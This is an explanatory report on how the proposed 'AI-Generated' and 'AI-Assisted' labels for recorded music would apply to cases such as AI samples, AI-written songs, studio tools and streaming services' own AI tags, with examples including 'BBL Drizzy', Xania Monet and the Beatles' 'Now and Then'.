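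Legislation could reach more people. The NO FAKES Act, a proposed US law, would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. SAG-AFTRA delegates spoke in support of a resolution on the act at a trade union convention in June 2026, according to the *Summer 2026* issue of SAG-AFTRA's magazine (2026).

### AI backing vocals

A recording with a human lead singer, human players and AI backing vocals is AI-Assisted, as in ARIA's example. The label is the same whether a model synthesised the backing vocals or converted a real singer's voice, so the uncertainty about converted lead vocals doesn't extend to backing vocals.

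It is sometimes less obvious which vocal is the lead. Suppose a rapper performs the verses of a song and an AI voice sings the chorus, the part most people remember. The chorus is still a lead vocal, so AI-Generated is probably the right label. The same goes for a duet between a human and an AI singer, because the sponsors made no exception for recordings that also have a human lead. But an AI voice that echoes the ends of a human singer's lines is a backing vocal in the ordinary sense.

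For cases in between, a supplier could ask whether a human who sang the AI part would expect a credit as a featured artist. If so, the part is probably a lead vocal. The test isn't perfect, since record companies have sometimes left the singers of famous dance choruses uncredited, but this question is easier to answer than whether a part is "primary".

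## Human singers with AI-made instruments and samples

A recording with a human lead vocal is still AI-Generated if AI supplied a "key instrumental performance". The label for a singer without a band therefore depends on where the accompaniment came from, and software can now supply all of it.

### How software adds instruments to a voice

According to Music Business Worldwide, Suno's Add Instrumentals feature generates a whole backing track for an uploaded vocal, based on a text prompt describing the music. The feature came with Suno's v4.5+ update in July 2025, which RouteNote's *Suno users can now generate music around their own vocals and instrumentals* welcomed as a help to "real artists".

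Suno Studio, launched in September 2025, generates drums, synthesisers and other parts one at a time to fit audio the user already has (Suno, 2025). Each part is a stem, an audio file that holds one layer of a track. In the keyboard example in Suno's *Introduction to Studio*, the user adds a track, describes the part and gets two versions. The user then picks one or joins the best sections of both, as engineers have long done with several takes by a live player.

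Suno's *What's New* describes a "Sounds" mode in which a user chooses a key and a tempo and asks for a loop, a short passage that can repeat, such as a guitar riff or a bassline.

A singer can also start from a finished AI song, remove the AI voice and sing the part instead. Suno's *Advanced Stem Separation* suggests splitting a track this way for a singer who wants an instrumental to perform live. If the singer then released a recording made over that instrumental, the label would be the same as with Add Instrumentals, because AI generated the instruments in both cases, whether before or after the singer recorded the vocal.

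Suno built its v6 AI music models with the record companies Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Warner also helped propose the July chart principles, so it has an interest both in disclosure and in the software that artists would have to disclose.

### "BBL Drizzy"

The best-known AI-made sample comes from "BBL Drizzy", a title shared by at least two recordings. A third recording, by Sexyy Red and Drake, borrowed from one of them. News reports often confuse the three, which would not all get the same label.

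Willonius Hatcher, a comedian who performs as King Willonius, made the first recording of "BBL Drizzy" in April 2024, during a public feud between the rappers Drake and Kendrick Lamar. According to Roytburg (2024), in *AI-generated 'BBL Drizzy' started as a Drake joke*, he wrote joke lyrics about a rumour that Drake had had cosmetic surgery and put them into Udio, a music generator, which set them to a vintage-sounding soul voice. In HOT 97's *'BBL Drizzy' Creator King Willonius On AI & Black Music*, Hatcher said that the process took 10 or 15 minutes. It sounds more laborious in MusicRadar's *People think you just press a button and make a hit song*, which describes "trial and error" and repeated extensions of the track until it sounded the way he wanted. Either way, the label would be AI-Generated, because AI produced the lead vocal and the instruments, and Hatcher's lyrics don't affect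 the label.

The second recording is a beat, the backing track that a rapper performs over. The producer Metro Boomin built it around a sample, or reused piece of audio, from Hatcher's track and posted it on SoundCloud on 5 May. He offered $10,000 and a free beat for the best rap over it. Hatcher told HOT 97 that he recognised his own lyrics in the beat, so the AI voice was still there. AI-Generated is probably the right label for the beat too, because no human sings or raps a lead on it and the part that people remember came from Udio. One could argue for AI-Assisted on the grounds that a beat has no lead vocal, only a sung sample, and that Metro Boomin's own production is the main creative element.

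Metro did not know that AI had made the track he was sampling. If the labels had existed then, he could honestly have declared no AI use. Suno exports generated stems and loops as ordinary audio files, so the same could happen to any producer who gets one from someone else. Hypebot reported that Suno has pointed to its investment in watermarking and audio fingerprinting, which might help a later user identify such a file.

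The third recording is "U My Everything", which Sexyy Red and Drake released on 24 May. Tay Keith produced it, and the music switches to "BBL Drizzy" in the middle of Drake's verse, according to REVOLT.

Reports disagree about which version of "BBL Drizzy" the track sampled. REVOLT wrote that the track switched to Metro's instrumental, and Complex also named Metro's version as the source. The Decoder's *Drake's latest hit samples AI-generated music* reported that it used part of the song Hatcher had generated. The credits support The Decoder's account because they list Hatcher as a songwriter but don't list Metro as a writer or producer, though they don't prove it, since Hatcher's words are on both recordings. In either case, the AI-made audio originally came from Udio.

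Complex, drawing on Billboard, called "U My Everything" the first official release with an AI-generated sample. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, since even a producer as experienced as Metro Boomin used an AI recording without realising it.

Hatcher was paid for the sample's lyrics, which the labels ignore, but not for its AI-made audio, which would determine the label. His lawyer regarded the recording as public domain, free for anyone to use, but Hatcher owned the lyrics. Roytburg reported that Hatcher received a cash advance and a share of the publishing income under a deal that the lawyers finished after the track came out.

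### Is a sample a "key instrumental performance"?

Sexyy Red and Drake perform the lead vocals on "U My Everything", so its label depends on the AI-made sample. Neither label's definition mentions samples.

An AI-generated sample contains a performance generated by AI, although one could argue that it is only a piece of audio that a producer has chosen and placed. If a generated piano loop runs through a whole song and provides its harmony, there seems to be little reason to count it for less than a generated piano part of the same length.

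The better argument for the milder label is that a sample can be one expressive element among many. "U My Everything" lasts three minutes and 45 seconds, and most of it comes before the switch, in a part that samples a 1994 Jamie Foxx single. Since the label covers the whole track, a passage in one verse probably does not make AI the source of the "primary portion". AI-Assisted therefore seems the better label, but confidence is only moderate because the track made news for its AI-made sample and Drake raps the sample's title phrase. It is not the kind of short background sample that ARIA considers too minor to matter.

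A sample that includes singing can also be hard to label, because the sponsors' examples cover a lead vocal and a key *instrumental* performance. A sung hook behind a rapper may be neither, even if it is the most memorable sound on the recording. The recording could then get the stronger label only if the hook counted as a "primary portion", which is a vaguer term.

One way to judge a track is to imagine it without the sample. "U My Everything" would lose a talked-about passage but keep both rappers and most of its music, while Metro's beat would lose its voice and much of its tune. By this test, a rapper who performed over Metro's beat from start to finish would have made an AI-Generated recording, even though "U My Everything" would be AI-Assisted. The difference is defensible because the AI material runs through all of the first recording but only part of "U My Everything".

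Heavy editing could change which label fits. Hip-hop relies on cutting up and reshaping existing songs, as The Skinny's *Bars, Beefs & Butt Lifts* noted. If a producer cuts a generated guitar phrase into single notes and plays a new melody with them on a set of pads, a human has performed that melody, and AI supplied only the sound. AI-Assisted would then be reasonable, but not if the producer only repeated the original phrase with a little more bass.

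### Four constructed recordings

The four recordings in this table are constructed examples, not real releases, and their labels are a reading of the July wording.

| Constructed recording | Likely label | Deciding words | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human singer and band, with AI strings in one chorus | AI-Assisted | "some expressive elements" | High |
| A human singer over a fully generated backing track | AI-Generated | "key instrumental performance" | High |
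| A guitar instrumental with a human guitarist and AI drums | AI-Assisted if the drums only keep time | "primary instruments" | Low |
| An electronic track that a person programmed, with one generated synthesiser line | AI-Assisted unless the line is the main hook | "performed" and "key" | Moderate |

The AI-made strings are the easiest case to label because people performed the lead vocal and the main instruments, and the strings only add colour for perhaps thirty seconds. The label would be less certain if the strings played the song's most memorable melody.

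The song with the generated backing gets the stronger label, AI-Generated, even if the singer wrote it and sang every note. Every instrument on the recording is AI-generated, so at least one key performance must be too, unless the backing is so faint that the track is practically unaccompanied. The recording also fails the AI-Assisted definition, because no human performed the primary instruments. Hypebot's summary of AI-Assisted doesn't mention who performed the vocal or the instruments, so a singer-songwriter who relied on it could easily choose the wrong label.

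The guitar instrumental is much harder to label, and two careful producers could reasonably disagree about it. A human played the guitar, which takes the place of a lead vocal, but drums are arguably a primary instrument in a rock trio. If they are, the recording cannot be AI-Assisted. If the AI drum part also has long fills and a solo, AI-Generated is the better label. ARIA's view that AI drum machines are too minor to affect chart eligibility supports giving the drums less weight, but a machine that repeats a simple pattern is different from a model that imitates an expressive drummer.

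If programming counts as performing, the electronic track's label depends on how important the generated line is. A soft pattern behind the chords is one expressive element, but the main riff is a key performance, even if a person programmed the other fifteen parts.

### Programmed and sampled music

The phrase "performed the lead vocal and primary instruments" describes a band well because each instrument has an identifiable player. It is harder to apply to much hip-hop and electronic music, where nobody plays a part from beginning to end. A producer may draw the drums on a screen, sample the chords from an old record and build the bass from one repeated note.

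Drawn notes are usually stored as MIDI, a format that holds instructions for playing music instead of sound. Suno, which added MIDI to Studio in 2026, explains that a MIDI clip contains the pitch, timing and loudness of each note, and a digital instrument turns the notes into audio. If a person enters the notes and an ordinary synthesiser plays them, no generative AI is involved, so there is nothing to label.

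Studio 2.0 can split that work between a person and AI in two ways. In one, a producer writes a bassline in MIDI and asks the model for an audio "cover" of it. The producer chooses the notes and AI generates the sound, much as in voice conversion. ARIA accepts voice-to-instrument tools as AI-assisted, which supports using the "AI-Assisted" label here if the output follows the notes closely.

The producer can also ask the chat bar for a MIDI clip and play it through a conventional synthesiser, so that AI chooses the notes but ordinary software makes the sound. The sponsors' distinction between songs and recordings does not settle whether AI has generated a composition or a performance in this case. If the clip is a composition, it is outside the scheme and needs no label. But it could also count as a performance, because it sets the timing and loudness of every note, which in a drum part are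 most of what a drummer contributes.

Samples cause a different problem, because the human performance may have been recorded decades earlier for a different song. Suppose one producer builds a beat from a 1970s soul record, and another builds one from an AI-generated imitation with the same skill and effort. The first beat needs no label, while the second may be AI-Generated. This difference makes sense for a label that tells listeners about AI, because only the first beat contains musicians' playing.

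The sponsors could fix part of this by changing "performed" to "performed or programmed". They would still need to say whether a sample's status depends on who played on the source or on the producer who reshaped it.

### Should the rule be strict?

Under a strict rule, a recording with a generated backing track or a prominent AI sample would get the "AI-Generated" label no matter how much a human sang or edited. A looser rule would give more weight to the singer's and producer's work.

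Session musicians have the most obvious interest in strict labeling. Suno promotes its generated stems as "eliminating the need for sample libraries or additional musicians". Producers who sell beats and loops could also lose work. Uwonda Carter, one of the lawyers who negotiated Hatcher's deal, warned that free AI music could hurt "loop producers", who earn a share of publishing income, according to The Decoder. Othello Beats, a producer who has worked with Pop Smoke and Meek Mill, told Roytburg that computers could copy and rework past songs on a far larger scale than people can, though he did not yet feel threatened. Martin Clancy, a music professor who chairs an AI ethics committee at the engineering body IEEE, thought free AI samples would endanger the income of everyone below the stars, a group he loosely put at "like 98% of people" trying to live from music. These predictions date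 from 2024.

The union statement in the July release is more general. IMPALA quotes Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA as saying that performers deserve a marketplace that "recognizes, values, and protects human creativity". No union devoted to instrumentalists signed the announcement.

The AI-Generated label can affect whether human musicians are hired if listeners avoid recordings that carry it or if charts exclude them, as ARIA's now do. If the label applies to songs with a generated backing track, an Australian singer who wants a hit has a practical reason to use human players. Applying it to those songs also prevents someone from generating a complete song, replacing the AI voice with a quick vocal of their own and presenting the result as mostly human.

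Producers and their lawyers have argued that what people do with AI deserves more respect. Hatcher told Roytburg that the software let him "do my art at a very high level". He said that without it he would have needed a singer, a band and a studio, and the track "just wouldn't have happened", so "BBL Drizzy" probably took no work from session players. In the same article, the entertainment lawyer Jason Boyarski said it was hard to imagine a producer using an AI-created song without making meaningful changes. In MusicRadar, the lawyer Scott Keniley compared AI with Pro Tools, the recording software that let people make music in a room without musicians. He argued that the value lay in "the art of using Pro Tools", including the ability to warp and alter samples.

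Keniley was discussing who should own AI music, and his comparison to Pro Tools works less well for labeling it. Pro Tools mostly records and edits parts that come from somewhere else, while a music generator creates the parts. Listeners may want to know that no human played an instrument on a track, even if a person put a great deal of creativity into it.

For fully generated backing tracks, the strict rule is closer to the July text and more useful to listeners. The case for a looser rule is stronger for samples, because a producer can change a sample until little of the AI's phrasing is left. The strict rule also disadvantages singer-songwriters who can't afford a band, because they get the stronger label even for songs they wrote and sang themselves.

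## AI-written songs, human lyrics and studio tools

The sponsors left lyrics, composition, music videos and cover art out of the system "at this point", so a song written entirely by AI needs no label if people sing and play it. Some uses of AI in the audio also need no label, because a recording is AI-Assisted only if the tool is generative and its contribution is expressive.

### Xania Monet and her mirror image

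Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, an AI-generated R&B singer she created in 2025. Jones signed a contract with Hallwood Media after bidding that reached $3 million. According to AfroTech, Jones often builds her lyrics from poems she has been writing since she was 24, and the single "How Was I Supposed to Know?" came from the death of her father when she was eight. She puts the words into Suno with prompts such as "soulful vocals", "slow tempo", "light guitar" and "heavy drums". Suno returns several versions, which she reviews and adjusts until she has one she likes.

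Jones said that the lyrics come "100%" from her, according to Simpson's *Xania is an extension of me*. Her manager's figure of about 90 percent, reported in The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media*, refers to how much of the writing draws on personal experience, so it doesn't contradict her claim.

The recordings are AI-Generated under the July definitions because the AI lead vocal is enough by itself. They are arguably not "entirely prompt-generated", since Jones supplies finished lyrics, but neither the lyrics nor her work in choosing and adjusting versions changes the label.

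Suppose a singer asks a chatbot for lyrics and a music generator to set them to a tune. The singer learns the song, hires a band and records it in a studio, keeping none of the generated audio. This recording gets no label, although no person wrote any of the lyrics or music. If the producer kept even a generated string part from the demo, the recording would probably be AI-Assisted, but only because of that part.

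Jones could change how her own song is classified by having a singer and a band re-record it, much as Haven did by replacing the AI-altered vocal on "I Run".

The organisations that collect royalties for songwriters would treat the two songs the opposite way. In October 2025 ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, the main such societies in the US and Canada, agreed to register songs that combine AI-generated material with human authorship and to refuse songs made entirely with AI (BMI, 2025). Monet's songs seem to qualify as partly human. *Xania Monet Monet Monet* (Ranade, 2025) describes the legal problem as one in which a person contributes lyrics and prompts while AI generates the melody, harmony and vocal. The chatbot song would not qualify. The societies would therefore refuse the song whose recording has no label and probably accept the one whose recording has the strongest label. Few listeners would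 guess this, but neither result is a mistake, because the societies deal with songs and the labels apply to recordings.

### Reasons for leaving songs out

The sponsors did not explain the exclusion. The most likely reason is that most of them represent companies that release recordings, while the rights in a song usually belong to its writers and their publishers. A record company knows who sang on its recording because it paid for the session, but it may not know how an outside songwriter wrote the song. If each record company made its own declaration, the same song could also be marked as AI-written on one album and human-written on another.

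Songwriters might also have resented a labelling rule for songs set by IFPI and RIAA, which represent record companies. *Artists Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals Without Meaningful Consent* (2026), an open letter of 22 June whose signatories include songwriter bodies, made a similar complaint that record companies and publishers were negotiating AI deals without meaningfully consulting artists and songwriters. The letter concerns licensing and pay, not labelling.

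AI help with lyrics is also hard to verify. Detection software may find traces of a generated voice in the audio, but a human singer sounds the same whoever wrote the words. The songwriters' organisation BMI asks for neither a recording nor the lyrics when someone registers a song, and relies on what that person says. The MLC, which collects royalties for songs from US streaming services, refuses songs made entirely with AI but will not help a writer determine whether a particular song qualifies.

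Even an honest songwriter would need to know how much AI help counts. One writer asks a chatbot for a rhyme, another asks for ten choruses and keeps one line, and a third pastes in the whole result. This problem isn't limited to the IFPI-RIAA labels. *Songwriting 2.0*, a law review article, calls on the Copyright Office and the royalty societies to clarify what "partially AI-generated" means.

These are decent reasons for a first version, but they don't show that covering songs is impossible. The July scheme already relies on suppliers to disclose AI backing vocals and guitar parts, which are often hard to check too. Suppliers already collect the writers' names before they deliver a track, so they could ask about AI at the same time. The US Copyright Office has registered more than a thousand works whose applicants disclosed and disclaimed AI-generated material, according to an interview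 published by the Library of Congress (2025). Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reported that Apple Music also has a tag for AI-generated lyrics and other parts of a composition.

### What listeners may assume

The main objection to the exclusion is that people may take a missing label to mean that a human wrote the song. The sponsors encouraged this reading in places. In the release on IMPALA's website, Harvey Mason jr. of the Grammys said the initiative keeps "creativity, authorship, and artistic intent" at the centre "of every song", but the labels don't cover authorship of the song. Moiya McTier of the Human Artistry Campaign was more careful and referred to AI in the "recordings" that fans hear.

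An AI-Assisted label could mislead listeners even more than no label. Suppose a human singer and band perform the chatbot song, with one AI-generated harmony vocal added. The recording fairly easily meets the definition of AI-Assisted, which requires that it "expresses human creativity". A listener who looked up the definition would have good reason to think that AI had added a detail to a human song, when in fact people had performed a song written by AI. The sponsors excluded composition from the system, so it is hard to argue that the AI songwriting keeps the recording from being "created substantially by humans".

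A black AI-Generated tile on Xania Monet's songs might cause the opposite mistake, leading people to assume that software wrote the lines about Jones's father. The tile would, however, help correct the belief that Monet is a real person. Fans have written letters to the persona, and the CBS interviewer told Jones that they think Monet is real. Apple Music's biography of Monet avoids both mistakes by describing the recordings as a combination of Jones's lyrics and a generative AI program, but that description is too long for an icon.

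Streaming services could explain the exclusion in a note that opens when someone taps the icon. But the listeners most likely to be misled about an AI-written song wouldn't see the note, because the track they are looking at has no icon.

If the sponsors add songwriting later, they should probably give it a separate marker, because adding it to the existing labels would make them harder to understand. A song written by a chatbot and performed by a human band might become AI-Generated, AI-Assisted or something in between, and listeners could no longer tell from the icon whether the singer was real.

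Videos and cover art raise a smaller version of the same problem. A song played entirely by a band needs no label if only its video is AI-generated. Track labels are poorly suited to disclosing how a cover was made, because one cover often serves a whole album and musicians seldom make the artwork themselves. Leaving out images matters little when the cover is abstract, but it matters more when the cover is a photograph of an invented singer, because pictures can be the main evidence that a performer exists.

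### What songwriters and publishers have asked for

No major songwriter or publisher body appears to have commented publicly on the July exclusion. These bodies have previously expressed general support for transparency, though most of their earlier statements are about pay and the use of songs to train AI.

The European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA, 2026), which represents over 30,000 composers and songwriters, came closest to addressing the subject in March, when it welcomed a European Parliament resolution that called for clear labels on "purely AI-generated content" on digital platforms. Such labels wouldn't obviously cover a human performance of an AI-written song, since the track as a whole isn't purely AI-generated. In separate recommendations to a parliamentary committee, the alliance asked for the EU's rules on labelling AI output to become clear obligations for AI services.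 That would put at least part of the duty on the companies that make the software instead of on songwriters.

Roberto Neri, chief executive of the Ivors Academy, a British association of songwriters and composers, said the academy was working with industry partners "to ensure transparency in AI-generated music". According to MusicRadar, he warned that it was prepared to call for legislation if the industry's solutions fell short. Neri also complained that record companies usually negotiate with streaming services first and leave publishers to compete for a smaller share. Songwriters who share that view may not want record companies to lead on AI labels for songs too.

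A composition label would help songwriters who compete with AI-written songs, but it could embarrass those who use AI themselves. ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN accept partly AI-generated songs, explaining that writers increasingly use such tools, and the head of ASCAP said AI "can be a powerful tool for our members". *Songwriting 2.0* asks whether publishers should discourage their writers from using AI, to keep songwriting human, or encourage it so that fewer writers are needed in a session. A publisher that encouraged it might not welcome a label on the resulting songs.

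### "Now and Then"

The Beatles' "Now and Then", released in November 2023, would almost certainly need no label under the July definitions, although it became famous as a song made with AI. John Lennon recorded the demo at home in New York in the late 1970s. The producer Giles Martin told the programme World Cafe that it was "just John playing the piano with TV in the background" (Michigan Public, 2023). The other Beatles considered finishing the song in the 1990s but gave up, partly because of the sound of the tape.

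The solution came from Peter Jackson's documentary series *Get Back*. Jackson's team had trained a machine learning system to recognize individual instruments so that it could separate the sounds mixed together on old recordings. In 2022 the surviving Beatles used the same methods to isolate Lennon's voice from the cassette, according to Fortune (2023). Such software typically estimates how much of the sound at each moment and frequency belongs to the voice, and keeps that part. Similar tools are now common in apps and music software, according to MusicRadar's *How AI helped us hear the "final" Beatles song*.

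When Paul McCartney first mentioned AI in a radio interview in June 2023, some fans assumed that a model would imitate Lennon's voice. McCartney replied that "nothing has been artificially or synthetically created" and that the band had cleaned up existing recordings, according to MusicRadar (2023).

The labels need to distinguish between recovering a performance and generating one. Lennon sang those words, with that timing, into a cassette recorder, and the software removed the sounds covering his voice instead of generating a new vocal. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, because where the piano and the voice overlap, the software has to estimate how Lennon's original singing would have sounded alone. If the producers had instead trained a model on Lennon's records and had it sing a new verse, the model would have produced a performance that Lennon never gave, and the recording might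 well have been AI-Generated.

An AI-Assisted icon on "Now and Then" would therefore do harm, even if the supplier added it out of caution, because it would seem to confirm what the confused fans believed in 2023.

### Noise removal, tuning, mixing and mastering

The definition of AI-Assisted excludes tools that aren't generative, however much they change the music, and generative tools that contribute nothing expressive. The announcement doesn't list exempt tools, so suppliers have to decide for themselves what counts as generative and expressive.

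"Expressive" is vaguer than "generative", but US copyright practice offers some help. In the Library of Congress interview, a Copyright Office official distinguished AI that enhances a person's expression from AI that is the source of the expressive choices. The July labels don't follow copyright law, and a supplier needn't follow it when choosing a label, but it is sensible to ask which of the two a studio tool does.

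The table interprets the July text to apply the two labels to common uses of AI. Each row assumes that the recording contains no other AI.

| Use | Does a model generate new sound? | Is the contribution expressive? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hiss or hum | No | Hardly ever | No label |
| Separating a voice from a piano | Not in the ordinary sense | Hardly ever | No label |
| Conventional pitch correction | No | Sometimes | No label |
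| Software that sets volumes and effects in a mix | No | Often | No label |
| Automatic mastering | Not usually | Slightly | No label |
| Rebuilding lost or damaged sound | Yes | Depends on how much is missing | Uncertain |
| Regenerating a vocal to improve it | Yes | Usually | Uncertain, perhaps AI-Assisted |
| Adding a new harmony or background part | Yes | Yes | AI-Assisted |

Pitch correction software measures each sung note and moves it towards the right pitch. Most producers use it discreetly, but on Cher's "Believe" in 1998 the producers made the correction so abrupt that it became the record's most recognisable feature. The effect is expressive but not generative, because the software only shifts notes that Cher sang. A label requires both, so "Believe" would not need one today.

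A newer tool might correct a vocal's pitch by generating the whole vocal again, with smoother phrasing. This is technically closer to voice conversion, though the producer may think of it as tuning. ARIA's answers for the Australian charts support the AI-Assisted label here if the tool materially changes the performance. Material changes probably include redesigning every line, but not replacing one cracked note.

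The table makes mixing look more settled than it is. In dub reggae, the engineer's cuts and echoes are much of the art, so mixing can be expressive. If AI chooses the echoes, it arguably makes expressive choices, but it does so by setting the controls of ordinary effects. Those effects process sound that people recorded, which is hard to describe as generating anything. The answer could change if a model took in the separate parts and produced a finished mix as new audio.

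Mastering is the last adjustment of a track's loudness and tone. An automatic service does this by analysing the finished mix and setting a few processors. This use of AI probably doesn't require a label. ARIA treats AI mastering as too minor to affect chart eligibility, and it would be odd for a label on streaming services to be stricter.

Restoration covers the widest range of work, from filling a click that lasts a hundredth of a second, which is a repair even if a generative model does it, to inventing four missing bars of a damaged piano solo, which is a performance. The sponsors have not indicated where in that range a repair becomes an expressive element.

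The everyday meaning of "AI-assisted" makes mistakes more likely. The law firm CMS wrote that "AI-assisted automation" is already widespread in music-making, from pitch correction to vocal isolation. The distributor RouteNote described the AI-Assisted label as being for mostly human music that uses AI in "the creative or production process". A musician who relied on that summary could easily declare a mastering service. If enough musicians did so, the white tile would appear on a large share of ordinary recordings, and listeners would learn very little from it.

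A list of exempt tools would soon be out of date because software companies keep adding generative features to existing products. The sponsors would do better to exempt functions, such as removing noise, correcting the pitch of recorded notes and adjusting loudness. Producers could then check what a tool did to the recording without having to work out whether the "AI" in its description was technical or just marketing.

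## How streaming services, charts and awards draw the categories

Several large streaming services had their own rules for AI music before IFPI and RIAA announced the two labels, and others have written rules since. These rules classify different things. Spotify's song credits describe parts of a recording and its AI Persona badge describes an artist, while Deezer and Tidal look only for recordings made entirely by AI. A supplier therefore can't always infer the right answer for one service from the answer it gave another.

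### DDEX and Spotify's song credits

The DDEX disclosure standard lets a supplier state in the metadata where AI contributed to a track. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would support the standard, and gave vocals, instrumentation and post-production as examples of AI contributions a supplier could disclose. According to Hot Press' *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music* (2025), Spotify banned AI music only if it was "spam" or "slop", so accounts such as the Velvet Sundown could keep uploading.

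Spotify began testing AI disclosures in its song credits in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide reported that they appear only if the artist chooses to declare AI use through a record company or distributor.

These credits avoid the hardest questions in the July definitions. A supplier can credit AI with the drums without deciding whether the drums are a "primary" instrument, and Spotify doesn't have to judge how much AI is too much. The credits can also cover uses of AI that the July labels don't. If AI was used only to mix a track, the supplier could disclose that as post-production, although the track probably needs no label in the IFPI-RIAA system.

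A distributor could use these disclosures to work out many, but not all, of the July labels. If the metadata shows only that AI made "vocals", the distributor still needs to know whether they were lead or backing vocals. Working out the disclosures from a label is harder, because a distributor that has stored only "AI-Generated" can't tell Spotify which parts AI made without asking the artist.

### Spotify's AI Persona badge

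Spotify also has a separate badge for AI Personas, which its *AI Persona Badging* defines as artists whose visual identity is an AI-generated, photorealistic person whom a listener could mistake for a real one. The badge "doesn't mean that the music itself was AI-generated".

Artists have been able to declare themselves AI Personas since 11 August 2026, and Spotify planned to start showing the badges in mid-September. Spotify also reviews profiles itself, beginning with artists whose audience is above a certain size, so the labelling of smaller acts depends more on self-declaration. Listeners can click on a badge to see whether the artist declared it or Spotify assigned it. They can also report profiles they suspect, and artists can appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

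Spotify leaves artists with the AI Persona badge out of suggested playlists unless a listener chooses to receive them. It has announced no such exclusion for songs that disclose AI use in their credits.

A songwriter who records everything with human musicians but uses an invented, photorealistic face could get the badge, even though the recordings need no July label. If somebody generates whole albums from prompts and illustrates them with a cartoon fox, every track is AI-Generated but the badge does not apply. Xania Monet is a more typical case. If the profile shows a realistic invented woman, the badge applies because of the image, and the AI-Generated label applies because of how the recordings were made.

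The badge appears in playlist track listings as well as on the artist's profile and in search results, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Listeners who see a badge containing "AI" in a list of tracks may still read it as a label for the music.

### Apple Music's four tags

Apple Music introduced its Transparency Tags in March 2026. There are four, and a supplier can use several at once:

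- Track, for AI in the sound recording
- Composition, for AI-generated lyrics or other parts of the song
- Artwork, for AI in an album's still or moving cover images
- Music Video, for AI in the visual content

The Track tag applies when AI generated a "material portion" of the recording. According to Music Business Worldwide, Apple does not define the phrase and leaves suppliers to decide what qualifies, as it does with genres. A material portion is presumably less than the "primary portion" in the July definition, so every AI-Generated recording should get the Track tag. Some AI-Assisted recordings should get it too, such as one with a prominent AI string section. But a recording with two seconds of AI backing vocals might be AI-Assisted in the July system and carry no tag on Apple Music.

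Apple has one level for recordings where IFPI and RIAA have two, but Apple also covers songwriting, which the IFPI-RIAA system leaves out. A song written by a chatbot and performed by a human band needs no label under the July system but would need Apple's Composition tag.

The tags were optional at first, and Apple's technical specification treated a missing tag as "none". In an email to the industry on 20 August, Apple said suppliers would have to tag any content in which AI made a material portion. This requirement specifically included "AI platform generated" tracks, which Apple defined as anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service", according to Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026). That wording is closer to "primary portion", but Apple did not give these tracks a separate label.

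Apple also told suppliers that listeners would see the tags "later this year" as "Made With AI" labels, according to *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026). The labels do not appear to have gone live by early December 2026.

According to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026), the label will appear on tagged music, compositions, artwork and videos. If the wording is the same for all four and listeners can't see which one it refers to, they could mistake a string quartet's album with an AI-generated cover for AI music.

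### Deezer's tag

Deezer has used detection software to tag fully AI-generated music since 2025, and by January 2026 it had tagged more than 13.4 million tracks. The software works without a declaration from the supplier. Deezer keeps tagged music out of its recommendations and removes fraudulent streams from the royalty pool.

Deezer's category is a subset of AI-Generated, which also covers, for example, a human band's recording with an AI singer. If Deezer replaced its tag with the black "AI" tile and changed nothing else, the tile would be correct wherever the detection was correct, but it would be missing from many recordings that should have it.

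### Tidal's June policy and December ban

Tidal, a streaming service owned by the payments company Block, changed its approach twice in five months. On 29 June 2026 it stopped paying royalties on music it identified as wholly AI-generated, and it planned to mark that music with an "AI" badge from 15 July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Tidal still accepted such music unless it impersonated an artist, deceived listeners or was linked to fraud.

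Tidal's June policy defined AI-generated music as "wholly or substantially" generated by AI, TechRadar reported. Applying the "substantially" part would have brought Tidal close to the July definition, but Tidal has acted only on the "wholly" part. Tidal's *AI Policy* attributes this to the limits of detection technology and the risk of false positives. Tidal promises to extend the rules to substantially AI-generated recordings as the technology improves, but concedes that for now even a track that is 99% AI-generated may go unlabelled.

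On 24 November Tidal announced that it would ban wholly AI-generated recordings from 9 December. It will delete those already in its catalogue, forbid distributors from delivering new ones, and reject any submission whose metadata identifies it as made solely with AI. Tidal will use detection software from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French research institute, to look for undeclared ones, according to Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*. The ban also covers Tidal Upload, its service for independent artists.

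Tidal said the earlier measures had not been enough. By its count, 43% of the tracks it received over the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated, and the share passed 60% on 6 November. About 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of its catalogue, carried the AI tag, and 94% of those came from Suno. Tidal expects to have deleted 29 million tracks by early 2027 and to reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day.

Few listeners will notice most of the deletions, because 96% of the tagged tracks had no plays in the previous three months. The other 4%, about a million tracks, were played at least once in that period.

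Human-written lyrics probably don't protect a wholly AI-generated recording on Tidal, which judges only the recording and takes no action over AI-generated compositions. Telisha Jones wrote the words to Xania Monet's tracks, but that is unlikely to protect them if Suno made all of the audio. A song written by a chatbot can stay on the service if a human band performs it.

The July labels would be of limited use to Tidal in enforcing this ban. Tracks labelled AI-Assisted would be allowed, but AI-Generated covers both tracks that Tidal bans and tracks that it accepts. If Tidal rejected every AI-Generated track, it would also reject human bands with AI singers. To separate the banned tracks from the accepted ones, it needs the more detailed metadata or its own detection.

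### Beatport, Bandcamp and other services

Beatport, a download store for dance music, has the scheme that looks most like the July system. In August 2026 it announced a ban on fully AI-generated songs and a tag for AI-assisted ones, according to Stereogum. The two systems probably differ on recordings that are only partly AI-generated. If a producer programs a house track and adds a wholly synthetic lead vocal, the recording is AI-Generated under the July definition, but Beatport would presumably sell it with the assisted tag because it isn't fully AI-generated. This case is not rare, since dance producers often build tracks around vocals supplied by someone else.

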